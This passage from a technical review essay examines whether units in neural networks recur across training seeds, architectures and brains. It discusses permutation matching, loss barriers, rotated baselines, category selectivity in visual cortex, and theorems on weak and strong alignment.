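max over λ of L((1−λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − [(1−λ)L(θ₁) + λL(θ₂)],

with λ running from 0 to 1. It measures how much worse the mixtures perform than the networks at either end. If it is close to zero, the networks have *linear mode connectivity*. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions found by ordinary training in wide networks are linearly connected once their units are in the right order.

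Ainsworth and colleagues removed the loss barrier between two very wide ResNets, trained independently on CIFAR-10, by reordering the units of one. A barrier remained between networks of normal width, and on ImageNet reordering reduced it by 67%. They also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect without a barrier, so the effect depends on which solutions training finds, not just on the architecture.

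The barrier can disappear for more than one reason, so its absence in wide networks does not show that they have the same units up to their order. One possible reason is that θ₁ and the reordered θ₂ are nearly the same weights, in which case their average would work well.

### Why a lower barrier need not mean a better match

Jordan and colleagues investigated why averaging often failed even after matching. If two paired units have the same variance and a correlation of r, their average has (1 + r)/2 times that variance. At r = 0.4, averaging removes 30% of the variance in the first layer alone. The loss grows through the network. In the VGG and ResNet50 networks they tested, the variance in the final layers fell by more than a factor of ten, so those layers responded almost identically to every image.

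Their remedy, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each unit in the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the average of the two original units' values. For a pair of ResNet18s with 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it raised the averaged network's accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from below 1% to 56.5%. REPAIR did not change the pairing of units in either case, so the CIFAR-10 barrier nearly vanished without any improvement in how well the units matched. Most of that barrier had come from shrinking variance.

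The type of normalization matters too. In ResNet20s at eight times the normal width, the matched and averaged network reached 90.3% accuracy with layer normalization, which rescales activity separately for each input, but only 32.3% with batch normalization, which uses fixed statistics at test time. After REPAIR, both were above 93%.

Brown and colleagues tested whether better-matched units explain the effect of width. The barrier between matched ResNet20s fell as the networks widened, even though permutation correlation hardly moved. It also fell when they averaged the networks without matching the units. Jordan and colleagues had missed this because they had not recomputed the batch normalization statistics in that comparison. Brown and colleagues then averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size. The loss of accuracy again shrank with width, even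 though a random network has no learned units to match.

Their explanation is that wide networks are more robust to noise, so each network can still function when the other's weights act as noise. In an idealized layer where N inputs carry the same signal, the signal grows in proportion to N, while contributions from unrelated random weights partly cancel and grow only as √N. Going from 64 to 2,048 channels would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √32, or about 5.7.

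Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*. They averaged very wide networks, both without matching and after weight matching, and measured the drop in accuracy at the midpoint.

| Network and dataset | Width | Barrier without matching (% accuracy) | Barrier with matching (% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
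| Multilayer perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Matching the units raised the average barrier in three of the four cases, though results varied a lot between merges. The merged networks' accuracy stayed high even when the units were reordered at random.

Ito and colleagues attribute this to how few units are active. In their wide networks, most units barely respond to anything, and the active units of two networks mostly have different positions in the layer. If only the first half of a layer is active in one network and only the second half in the other, the averaged layer contains both sets of active units at half strength. If each network's next layer also responds little to the other's units, the merged network behaves like an ensemble that averages the two networks' predictions. The signal halves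 at every layer, so Ito and colleagues rescale the final outputs before they compute the loss. This rescaling doesn't affect the predicted labels.

Here averaging works because units in corresponding positions are *not* similar. But most of these experiments used strong weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights toward zero. With a weaker penalty, the VGG-11 and ResNet20 networks had large barriers again, so the same mechanism may not explain the results of Brown and colleagues.

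Matching can lower the barrier without making the weights very similar. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, found that weight matching reduces the distance between two networks' weights less than people had assumed. Matching mainly aligns the directions along which the weight matrices have their strongest effects. A few of these directions can agree while most individual units still differ.

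### Sharing the first layers

Brown and colleagues also looked for a way to make two networks converge. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze those blocks, and trained the second network's remaining layers from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to raise permutation correlation significantly in both ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

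Another test fed the activity of one network's lower layers directly into the upper layers of the other. This *identity stitching* doesn't rotate or even reorder the units, so it works well only if units in the same position have similar roles. Sharing two early blocks lowered the error in this test too.

A likely reason is the residual connections, which carry the output of early blocks forward and let later blocks add to it. If later blocks must use coordinates set near the input, two networks with the same early coordinates should develop similar ones in later layers. Brown and colleagues tested part of this idea by removing the nonlinearity after each skip connection in a ResNet20, which made the path from early to late layers fully linear. The results hardly changed, so the convergence doesn't seem to depend on a linear path. But all the architectures they tried had some form of residual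 connection, so the experiment doesn't show whether networks without them would behave the same way.

Some of the increase may also come from copying. Suppose that half the variance of each residual unit comes from the shared blocks and half from unrelated additions by later blocks. Paired units would then correlate at 0.5 even if the later blocks had learned nothing in common. The stitching result suggests that copying doesn't explain the whole increase, since one network's upper layers could use what the other's lower layers had added.

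If so, much of the divergence between seeds begins near the input. The second network's upper layers started from new weights, but they ended up closer to the first network's when both received the same early features. Different seeds normally produce slightly different early features, and each network's later layers adapt to its own.

The stage of training may matter as well as the depth of the layer. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) found that nearly all the similarity between separately trained vision networks appears within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), well before accuracy levels off. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that weight matching can align lower layers earlier in training than higher ones.

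Freezing shared blocks is an easy way to fix a basis, and Brown and colleagues suggest it for interpretability research and for training networks in interchangeable parts. It provides little evidence about independent training, because both networks get their axes from the shared blocks.

### What a low match leaves open

Brown and colleagues rotated a layer to see whether one network could recover, but they did not rotate one of two trained networks and recompute permutation correlation. Their results show that the units of networks trained from two seeds are far from identical, but without that second test they don't show that random mixtures of units would match equally well.

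Basis privilege could grow with width even if permutation correlation stayed the same, because the missing baseline may fall with width. If two networks had the same uncorrelated units up to a random rotation, the best one-to-one pairing would give an average correlation of at most about 0.29 for 64 units and 0.08 for 2,048. A score of 0.4 would then be modestly above the baseline in the narrow layer but five times the baseline in the wide one. Real units are correlated, so the true baselines are higher, and they would have to be measured to establish whether they fall similarly.

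An average can also hide growth in the number of well-matched units. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) counts pairs of neurons, one from each of two models, that are each other's best match, and finds that the count grows as a power law with model size. Untrained networks did not show this trend. When the researchers shuffled one model's inputs so that the two models' responses no longer corresponded, only about 20 to 100 matches remained at any model size.

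The high score of untrained networks is also ambiguous, because a few strong shared components could produce it on any set of axes. In Pythia language models, de Varda and colleagues found that basis privilege was near zero before training and grew during training. Untrained image networks could likewise have a high raw match without recurring axes.

Kapoor and colleagues ran the rotated comparison on four architectures trained on ImageNet. For each architecture, they paired the units of two networks trained from different seeds in every convolutional layer, then applied a random rotation to one network and repeated the pairing. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across layers.

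| Architecture | Native axes | Rotated axes | Native score above rotated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 | 10–202% |
| ResNet50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 | 3–181% |
| VGG16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 | 22–81% |
| VGG19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 | 42–90% |

The percentages in Kapoor and colleagues' paper make sense as how much higher the native score is than the rotated score. The paper describes them as drops caused by rotation, but a score can't fall by 202% and stay positive. On this reading, the native units in one ResNet18 layer matched about three times as well as random mixtures.

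Kapoor and colleagues also found higher scores in trained networks than in untrained ones, whereas Brown and colleagues found the opposite for most widths. The studies differ in architecture and dataset, and Kapoor and colleagues used only the response at the center of each channel's map and scored the match on held-out images. Neither study establishes which difference explains the conflicting results. Khosla and Williams found an advantage for native axes in ResNet20s trained on CIFAR-10, as in Brown and colleagues' study, so that combination does not by itself prevent axes from recurring.

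Even on native axes, the lowest scores Kapoor and colleagues found were between 0.20 and 0.29. At those scores, a typical unit's partner explains less than 10% of the unit's variance. The advantage of native axes also varied widely. It was under 3% in one ResNet50 layer, although strong shared components may have raised the rotated score there.

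## Recurring axes in vision, hearing and sensory cortex

Two networks that differ only in their seed have the same architecture, training data and objective, any of which could explain why some of their axes recur. Khosla and colleagues compared systems with less in common in a study published in full in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They used several types of recordings from different brain systems, as well as deep convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. In each case, the native axes matched better than randomly rotated ones.

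Researchers already knew of one such case, the orientation-tuned neurons of the primary visual cortex. Yamins and Nayebi point out that similar units appear in the early layers of networks trained only to perform well on a later task. Khosla and colleagues extended the comparison to hearing and to higher-level brain regions, where a neuron or a *voxel* (the smallest volume that a brain scan measures) may respond mainly to faces or places.

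### What the compared systems have in common

Each kind of pair leaves different explanations open.

| Pair | What the two have in common | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Most genes, brain anatomy, much of their experience | Individual genes and life history |
| Two networks from different seeds | Architecture, objective, training data | Initial weights and usually data order |
| Two networks of different design | Natural images or sounds as training data | Architecture or objective, and initial weights |
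| A brain and a network | The same sense and similar natural inputs | Nearly everything else |

Khosla and Williams first compared ResNets that differed only in their seeds, and the pairs of networks that Kapoor and colleagues rotated also differed only in seed. Khosla and Williams also found above-chance alignment between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on different image collections. Khosla and colleagues varied the learning objective as well.

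A match between two people's brains could come from genes that lay out the cortex or from a lifetime of seeing similar things. A network has no genes, so inherited instructions can't explain the axes it shares with a brain. The two aren't completely unrelated, though, because engineers borrowed some of the design of convolutional networks from the visual system, including local filters and a sequence of processing stages.

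In the 162 vision models that Hebart analyzed, differences in architecture, objective, training data, size and performance did not explain which dimensions recurred across models. Models with more of these recurring dimensions better predicted both human similarity judgments and activity in macaque inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late visual area where neurons respond to whole objects.

De Varda and colleagues report that in sensory cortex, convolutional networks and language models, random rotations score lowest, native axes higher and the optimal rotation highest. Native axes come much closer to the optimal rotation in sensory cortex and convolutional networks than in language models, so searching over rotations in vision and hearing adds relatively little to what the native units already capture.

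Native axes can be close to optimal even when they match neurons only modestly. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) notes that networks explain only about half the variance of IT neurons, a figure that has barely changed in ten years. If the best weighted sum of a network's units explains half of a neuron's variance, its correlation with that neuron is √0.5, or about 0.71. No single unit or rotated axis can exceed that correlation, because each is also a weighted sum of the units.

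Mineault describes work by Muzellec and Kar, who found it harder to predict network units from brain activity than to predict neurons from network units. Some of the networks' dimensions apparently have no counterpart in the recorded neurons. A network can therefore predict brain activity well even if many of its axes don't recur in the brain at all.

Khosla and colleagues compared how well different models fit the brain and found that measures that depend on the axes can separate models that score alike on other measures. In *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems*, Prince (2024) proposed a related measure, *tuning reorientation*, which gives higher scores to models whose features need little remixing to predict brain activity. The amount of remixing needed can differ greatly between models that predict the brain equally well.

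*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) breaks voxel responses into components and compares those with a network's. Standard vision networks matched the ventral stream, which runs along the underside of the brain and supports object recognition, better than the dorsal or lateral streams. The method showed these differences more clearly than a conventional comparison of population geometry. It can separate groups of neurons that a single voxel mixes together, but the axes it finds depend on the assumption that the components are sparse.

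### Category-selective units without biological importance

Human visual cortex has regions that respond mainly to faces, places, bodies or food. One explanation is that these categories matter to survival and social life. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* argues that artificial networks challenge this account, because they also contain class-selective units even though the classes have no such significance for them.

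Networks trained with labels get some information about human priorities, since people chose the labels. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) addressed this in *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity* by using self-supervised learning, which doesn't require category labels. Their contrastive method trains a network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same image and differently to different images. The network developed category-selective representations without any mechanism designed for particular categories.

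The photographs could still carry human priorities into the network, because people point cameras at what interests them. Faces and food may therefore appear more often, and closer to the center, than they would in randomly collected views. The networks show that a category-tuned axis can develop without the category being important to the system itself, but importance could still affect brains by influencing what infants look at or strengthening tuning that would have developed anyway.

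*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports a more direct test of whether a model needs to see a category to prefer it. The researchers trained networks to predict the responses of individual brain regions, but withheld each region's preferred category from the training images. The models still mostly preferred that category, so the region's responses to other images must contain much of the information that defines its preference. A "face" axis may respond to general visual structure that is especially common in faces. However, the training targets came from the brains of people who had seen faces all their lives, so the experiment doesn't show that a brain deprived of faces would develop the same tuning.

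As with the concept detectors in AlexNet, two units can prefer the same category and still have different tuning curves. If the difference between faces and everything else accounts for half the variance in each unit's responses and the rest is unrelated between the units, their responses correlate at only 0.5.

*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* therefore compares responses image by image. Eight people viewed the same 515 natural images, and the researchers averaged the voxels within each of three brain regions. The median correlation between people was 0.98 in the fusiform face area, 0.99 in the extrastriate body area and 1.01 in the parahippocampal place area. Values can exceed 1 because the researchers divided each correlation by an estimate of how consistent a person's responses were from one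 set of trials to another. This is a very high level of agreement to compare networks against, and the paper concludes that selectivity in networks is a different phenomenon.

This conclusion is consistent with the rotation test, which requires only that native axes match better than random mixtures. The evidence for category axes without biological importance is probably strongest for the ventral stream, which standard networks match best. *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) describes a route through lateral and dorsal cortex that is tuned to biological and social content. A system's own needs might matter more there.

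### From voxels to neurons

Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow, and one voxel typically contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so agreement between voxels need not extend to single neurons. Suppose each neuron's tuning is the sum of a part shared by all neurons in the region, in every person, and an unrelated individual part with four times as much variance. Two neurons from different people then correlate at 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, however they are paired. Averaging 1,000 neurons in each person reduces the variance of the individual part to 0.004 times that of the shared part, so the averages correlate at 1/1.004, or above 0.99. Averaging could therefore explain the near-perfect agreement between people's face areas.

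Averaging over the neurons in each voxel can't by itself make voxels match better across people in the native basis than after a rotation. If each voxel mixed all kinds of neurons in random proportions, unrelated from person to person, a rotation would only produce more random mixtures and would not lower the match. When voxels do match better in the native basis, neurons with related tuning must be clustered in space, and similar clusters must exist in different people. That result supports recurring axes at the scale of clusters.

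A second concern is that neighboring voxels often respond alike, partly because they share blood vessels and partly because similar neurons lie close together. This usually lowers the basis privilege rather than inflating it. Suppose two people each have 1,000 voxels in ten groups of 100, with identical tuning within a group and uncorrelated tuning between groups. If both people have the same ten tuning curves, the native match is 1. A rotated axis is a random mixture of ten tuning curves rather than 1,000, so the best match among 1,000 such mixtures averages about 0.86. If all 1,000 voxels had uncorrelated tuning, that average would be 0.11. The duplication therefore reduces the basis privilege, which is the native match minus the rotated match, from 0.89 to 0.14.

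Correlated voxels make results look more certain than they are, because 1,000 of them provide far fewer than 1,000 independent observations. Comparing the size of the effect across people avoids this problem.

Electrode recordings come closer to single cells. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* used the features of a trained vision network to model the responses of recording channels in patients' brains. Some channels showed *axis coding*, in which a response rises steadily as images change along one direction in the space of features. This was true of 41% of visually responsive channels in the left fusiform gyrus, 44% in the right, and 25% in the left inferior temporal gyrus. Many of the preferred axes were easy to interpret, such as one from natural to artificial objects and another from inanimate to animate.

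Axis coding doesn't require neurons in different animals to have the same preferred axes. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* summarizes earlier work by Chang and Tsao, who described face identity in macaques with about 50 shared axes and modeled neurons as linear projections onto them. Two monkeys could use the same 50-dimensional space even if their neurons' preferred axes pointed in every direction within it. If each monkey had 1,000 neurons with random preferred axes, and variance were equal in all 50 dimensions, a neuron's correlation with its best match in the other monkey would average about 0.46. Rotating one monkey's axes would leave that average unchanged, so the basis privilege would be zero even though every neuron had a clear preferred axis.

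The same paper found graded, roughly linear responses in V4, an intermediate visual area. Each of the less selective neurons had its own axis, running from the images that activated it least to those that activated it most. It is still unknown whether many neurons share a small set of these axes. Showing that the axes of single neurons recur would require testing this across animals, with a rotated baseline.

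### Shared inputs

People and networks may have similar tuning simply because they receive similar inputs. Those inputs could be the images used in the test or the images each system learned from, and the two possibilities have different consequences.

The choice of test images can't by itself make the native axes score higher than randomly rotated ones, because if the axes are arbitrary, a further random rotation leaves the expected score unchanged for any set of images. A poor choice can still hide an advantage of the native axes, for example if a contrast between faces and landscapes dominates every tuning curve.

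Similar experience is a more serious possibility, although on its own it most directly explains a shared geometry, since two systems can arrange the same images similarly and still use different axes. But natural inputs may also single out some axes. In the earlier four-point square, the responses took two values along each native axis and three along each rotated one. A system that favored simpler response patterns could use that difference to find the native axes. If experience works this way, the recurring axes are real, and the inputs partly cause them.

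*Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* attributes the similarity between people and networks to the structure of the external world. *Representation Biases* reviews evidence that networks represent some features more strongly because they are simpler or more common in the training data. A brain and a network that both see many faces could therefore both respond strongly to them, which would make the two look more alike than their computations are.

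### The cost of a rotated code

Khosla and colleagues report that the native axes of brains and convolutional networks require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and that they improve generalization under biologically realistic constraints. Rotating the axes could affect all three properties.

Suppose 100 units each respond with a value of 1 to their own category and 0 to the other 99. A picture of a face activates one unit. After a random rotation of the response space, the same picture activates nearly every unit, with a typical response size of 0.1. The sum of the squared responses is still 1, but the sum of their absolute values rises to about 8. About half the responses are negative, which neurons can't represent directly because their firing rates can't fall below zero.

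Rotating the code also increases the wiring needed, for a similar reason. A later neuron that detects faces needs one connection to the native code and about 100 to the rotated one. It could recover the face signal exactly with all 100, but with only the ten strongest, its output would correlate at about 0.66 with the original face unit.

The effect on generalization depends on how the later stage learns. Some learning methods limit only the sum of squared weights, which stays the same when the weights are rotated along with the units. Such a method would learn the same function from the same examples in either basis. Rotation can change the number of connections and the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a method that limits either one can learn differently in the two bases. For example, the face detector needs a total absolute weight of 1 in the native basis and about 8 in the rotated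 one. Under a tight limit, the detector in the rotated basis either loses accuracy or needs more examples to determine which connections to keep. The claim about generalization therefore needs the qualifier "under biologically realistic constraints".

Rotating the code changes its axes but preserves its information, so for a given way of reading the code, any difference in the amount of wiring needed must come from the axes. This shows that the axes affect efficiency, but not that efficiency caused them to develop. Standard training of an image classifier doesn't penalize connections to a later brain area, yet these networks still develop recurring axes. Their low wiring requirements may therefore be a by-product of whatever produces the axes. Experiments that train networks toward or away from chosen axes test the cause more directly.

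In brains, evolution and development could plausibly favor short wiring and low activity, since both save energy and space. Brain scans provide only indirect evidence of such savings, because an fMRI voxel's response doesn't show whether a few of its neurons fired strongly or many fired weakly. De Varda and colleagues caution that sparsity doesn't guarantee another proposed benefit, keeping features from interfering with each other, and they did not test for it.

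### Single neurons or populations

Many neuroscientists who study population codes regard the tuning of single neurons as incidental. They point out that rotating the population's responses preserves everything a linear readout could extract. Under standard assumptions about noise, the geometry of those responses also determines how well an ideal observer could distinguish the stimuli. The choice of axes therefore seems irrelevant to what information a brain area makes available.

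The claimed advantages of native axes are a reply to this argument. Brains are not ideal observers, and their connections use resources, so one code can be harder to use than another that carries the same information. A neuroscientist who wants to predict the effect of silencing a group of neurons also needs to know the native axes, because silencing the same group in a rotated population would remove different information.

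*Mixed selectivity*, in which a neuron responds to several features of a task at once, is a different argument for the population view. De Varda and colleagues cite recordings from the frontal lobes of macaques in which many neurons responded this way and changed their tuning with the task's demands. Such neurons are hard to describe individually, but they can make a population more useful.

In the example with four photographs, u1 responds to animals and u2 to outdoor scenes. Suppose a task requires one response to an animal outdoors or an empty room, and another to an animal indoors or an empty field. No weighted sum of u1 and u2 can separate these two pairs with a single threshold. A third unit with the tuning curve u1 × u2 = (1, −1, −1, 1) solves the task by itself.

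This third unit has mixed selectivity, but no rotation of u1 and u2 could have produced it, because it combines them nonlinearly. This adds a dimension to the population's activity, which a rotation cannot do. A population can therefore have the benefit of nonlinear mixing and still have axes that recur across animals. Another animal trained on the same task might develop a neuron with the same mixed tuning curve, and the rotation test could detect the match.

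Neurons whose tuning changes with context are harder to reconcile with a fixed set of axes. A tuning curve measured while someone passively looks at pictures may not predict how the same neuron responds during a decision. Two brains that match during passive viewing may not match during a decision, so a claim that an axis recurs should specify the task as well as the stimuli.

Highly selective neurons need not recur across brains. De Varda and colleagues cite neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to one particular person or object in different formats. A neuron that responds only to one patient's sister would have no counterpart in someone who had never met her.

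The balance between selective and mixed tuning also varies within the visual system. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* relates brain responses to the dimensions people use to judge how similar objects are. These dimensions predicted the responses better than object categories did. Much of visual cortex responded to mixtures of many dimensions, while category-selective regions responded to only a few. On this account, a face region has sparser tuning than its surroundings, but the same dimensions describe both. De Varda and colleagues suggest that this variation extends beyond vision, with sensory cortex near the selective end and language, where rotation has a weaker effect, closer to the mixed end.

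## Why axes recur: a theorem on hard tasks and experiments on its causes

A brain and an image network that develop the same axes have little in common apart from similar inputs and similar problems to solve. Yamins and Nayebi argue that the similar problems may be enough to explain the match. They start from Cao and Yamins's *contravariance principle*, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, so any two solutions will be more alike. Their theorems make this precise for networks whose layers match after a linear change of coordinates. Under certain conditions, if two successive layers match in this way, their individual units must match too.

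The rotations in the earlier examples don't contradict this, because they involved only one layer. The theorem also takes the next layer into account.

### Weak and strong alignment

The theorem compares two networks by their pre-activations, written z, before ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

Networks A and B are *weakly aligned* at a layer if an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant, turns A's pre-activations into B's for every input in the task:

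z_B = T z_A + a.

The map must be injective, meaning it sends different patterns to different patterns and so loses none of A's information. Any invertible mixing of the units, such as a rotation, meets this requirement.

The networks are *strongly aligned* if each unit in A has its own partner in B with the same pre-activation, up to a nonzero scale factor. The partners can be in any order. The definition allows a scale factor because doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output.

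A unit's axis is *used* if the nonlinearity at that unit makes a difference to the next layer. This requires the task to include inputs on both sides of the unit's zero point, and the next layer to give the unit's output nonzero weight. ReLU has no effect on a unit whose pre-activation is positive for every input, and a unit whose pre-activation is always negative only outputs zero. Two units that switch on for exactly the same inputs share a zero point, so they count as one axis.

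### Why an affine map can't remove a bend

Suppose network A has two ReLU units whose pre-activations, z1 and z2, each range from −1 to 1. The next layer passes on their outputs, ReLU(z1) and ReLU(z2). Each output is linear except for a bend where its pre-activation crosses zero, so in the (z1, z2) plane the bends lie along one vertical line, z1 = 0, and one horizontal line, z2 = 0.

Network B has the same pre-activations rotated by 45 degrees, (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z2 − z1)/√2. The two networks are therefore weakly aligned at this layer. But B's units cross zero along the two diagonals, so their outputs bend there instead. Three inputs are enough to show that the next layers cannot also be weakly aligned.

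| z1, z2 | Outputs of A's units | Outputs of B's units |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.35, 1.06 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1.06, 0.35 |

B's second row lies halfway between its first and third, and it stays halfway whatever weights B's next layer applies. A's first two rows are identical, so an affine map from A to B would send them to the same point. B's third row would then have to be at that point too, because B's rows are evenly spaced. But A's third row differs from the other two, and an injective map would keep it different, so no injective affine map from A to B exists.

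The general proof for ReLU uses the same idea. Near a point where only unit j crosses zero, every other unit contributes at a constant rate, so any change of slope in the next layer comes from unit j, and this change is nonzero if the unit is used. An injective affine map can't remove or add bends, so if the networks are weakly aligned in both layers, B's next layer must bend at exactly the same inputs as A's. B can bend only where one of its own units crosses zero, so each used unit in A shares its zero line with a unit in B. Linear functions with the same zero line are multiples of each other, so the two units' pre-activations are proportional.

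But the scale factor can be negative, and then the tuning curves may differ. Suppose three units have pre-activations that always add up to zero. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, reversing the signs of all three leaves the sum of their outputs unchanged. One network could contain these three units and another their opposites, and both layers would still be weakly aligned. Before ReLU, each unit has a correlation of −1 with its partner. After ReLU, the two respond to opposite inputs, and their correlation is only about −0.47 if the pre-activations are Gaussian with mean zero. The match would therefore look mediocre in an experiment that records outputs after the nonlinearity.

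Yamins and Nayebi also prove the result for softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth relative of ReLU. Softplus has no sharp bend, so they identify each unit by the position and width of its curve. For softplus, partners must have identical pre-activations, because rescaling a unit changes the shape of its response.

### How many units have to match

Let m be the smallest number of used axes with which a network of the given architecture can reach a certain loss, and let d be the width of A's layer. If A reaches that loss, it has at least m used axes, each with a partner in B, so the matched fraction is at least m/d.

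Suppose a layer has 100 units and the task requires it to use 80 axes. Then at least 80% of A's units have an exact partner in B. The other 20 units might be idle or duplicates, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee them partners. If 15 of them are also used, they have partners too, so at least 95% of A's units are matched.

Real networks are never exactly affinely related, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. Let ω₁ be the root-mean-square error of the affine map at the layer, ω₂ the error at the next layer, and ‖W‖ the most by which B's next set of weights can stretch a pattern. The fraction of units that match with a score of at least θ is then no lower than

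m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d).

The score is 1 for an exact match. For pre-activations with mean zero, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, and a score of 0.5 to a correlation of 0.5. The constant κ is positive and depends on θ and the set of networks. In the example with m = 80 and d = 100, a combined error of 3κ lowers the guaranteed fraction from 80% to 71%, and an error of 9κ removes the guarantee.

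The proof shows that κ is positive but doesn't give its value, so researchers can't yet measure the errors for two trained networks and calculate how many units should match. The result does show that if two networks approach weak alignment in both layers during training, the axes that the task requires eventually match to any accuracy short of perfect.

Two networks' axes can match completely while the distances between their activation patterns differ, the reverse of the rotation examples. Suppose one network has one copy each of the earlier tuning curves u1 and u2, while another has three copies of u1 and one of u2. They have the same axes and are weakly aligned, but the four patterns that form a square with sides of 2 in the first network form a rectangle with sides of 2 and 3.46 in the second.

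### From the last layer to earlier ones

The theorem so far assumes weak alignment in two adjacent layers but doesn't explain why separately trained networks would have it. The *zippering* theorems assume alignment only in the last of the compared layers and work backwards to prove it for the earlier ones.

If the last layer is weakly aligned, an affine map turns A's final pre-activations into B's. Both networks then express the same function of the input as a weighted sum of ReLU outputs from the layer below. The two sums must bend at the same inputs, which determines the units in that layer up to order and positive scale. That layer is therefore aligned too, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn.

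This argument needs stronger conditions than the first theorem. As a function of the original image, a deep unit's pre-activation already contains bends from earlier layers, so its zero boundary can consist of many flat pieces, and matching one piece doesn't identify the whole unit. For ReLU networks, Yamins and Nayebi assume that all the selected pieces of one unit's boundary match pieces from a single unit in the other network, and that together they determine the unit's entire response. They also require each layer to be *minimal*, meaning that it has no duplicate units, no groups of units that cancel each other's bends, and every unit has at least one piece of boundary that no other unit shares.

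There are exceptions even among minimal networks. For example, two networks could each contain several layers that together pass their input through unchanged, but at different depths. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the remaining exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weights. Training doesn't choose weights uniformly, so it could still favor the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should, but leave the question open.

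Equal accuracy doesn't establish the theorem's starting condition either. The theorem requires an affine relation between all the scores, but two classifiers can give every image the same label while assigning quite different scores to the wrong classes.

An approximate version gives the fraction of units in an earlier ReLU layer that match with a score of at least θ. It is no lower than

1 − e²L₁²L₂²⋯ / ((1 − θ)²d),

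where e is the error at the last layer and each L is the most by which the error can grow in one step backwards. Suppose the error can double at every step, the layers have 100 units, θ is 0.5 and e is 0.1. Provided the errors remain small enough for the theorem to apply, at least 99.8% of units match one layer back, but the guarantee falls to 59% after five steps and disappears after six. In a deep network, the last layers would have to agree very closely for the guarantee to reach the first ones.

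The name comes from a pattern that Thobani and colleagues observed in AlexNet-like networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. According to Yamins and Nayebi, the networks were close to linearly aligned before each nonlinearity, less aligned after it, and more aligned again at the next pre-activations. They interpret this as a sign that the nonlinearities are used. The next layer's weights then suppress seed-specific activity and keep what the networks share.

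The repeated convergence supports the weak alignment that the first theorem requires. But the drop after each nonlinearity suggests that many units don't match. If every unit matched a unit in the other network up to a positive scale, the networks would remain aligned after the nonlinearity, because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z) when α is positive. The pattern fits a layer in which some axes recur and others are specific to the seed.

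### Wide layers and spare units

The bound m/d weakens as a network gets wider if the task doesn't require more axes. If the layer in the earlier example grows from 100 to 400 units and m stays at 80, the guaranteed fraction falls from 80% to 20%. Brown and colleagues found low permutation correlation in ResNet20s with between 64 and 2,048 channels in the final block. The widest network could reproduce the normal 64-channel one by setting its extra channels to zero, so it needs at most 64 axes to reach the same loss. At that loss, the bound guarantees a match for at most about 3% of its 2,048 channels.

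A wider network normally reaches a lower loss, which may require more axes. Yamins and Nayebi therefore expect m/d to be moderate or high in many real networks. They point out that the layers of image classifiers are fairly narrow for the variety of images in ImageNet. They also note that language models keep improving as their size, data and computing power grow together, which suggests that the added capacity is useful.

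That argument supports a rising m more than a high m/d. Suppose doubling a layer from 100 to 200 units lowers the achievable loss, and reaching the new loss requires 90 axes instead of 80. The guaranteed fraction then falls from 80% to 45%. The number of matches can therefore grow while the fraction shrinks. This would fit *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, which finds that larger models have more units that are each other's best match.

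Measuring m is difficult. Yamins and Nayebi suggest narrowing a layer, pruning units or retraining at restricted widths. If a network still reaches the same loss with 50 units, m is at most 50. But the guarantee requires a lower limit on m. To establish one, a researcher would have to show that no smaller network can reach that loss, including networks that training never finds.

Training can also use more axes than a task requires. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, discuss a task from Jarvis and colleagues that resembles the earlier one with four photographs. No single weighted sum of the first two coordinates can separate the classes, but a third coordinate separates them by a distance Δ. Trained ReLU networks use this third coordinate and represent the task with two neurons when Δ is large, but they use four neurons, one for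 each data point, when Δ is small. With large enough weights, the two-neuron solution works at any Δ above zero, so the task never requires four. Whittington and Dorrell show that a penalty on energy can explain the switch. Training can therefore select particular units for reasons that m doesn't capture.

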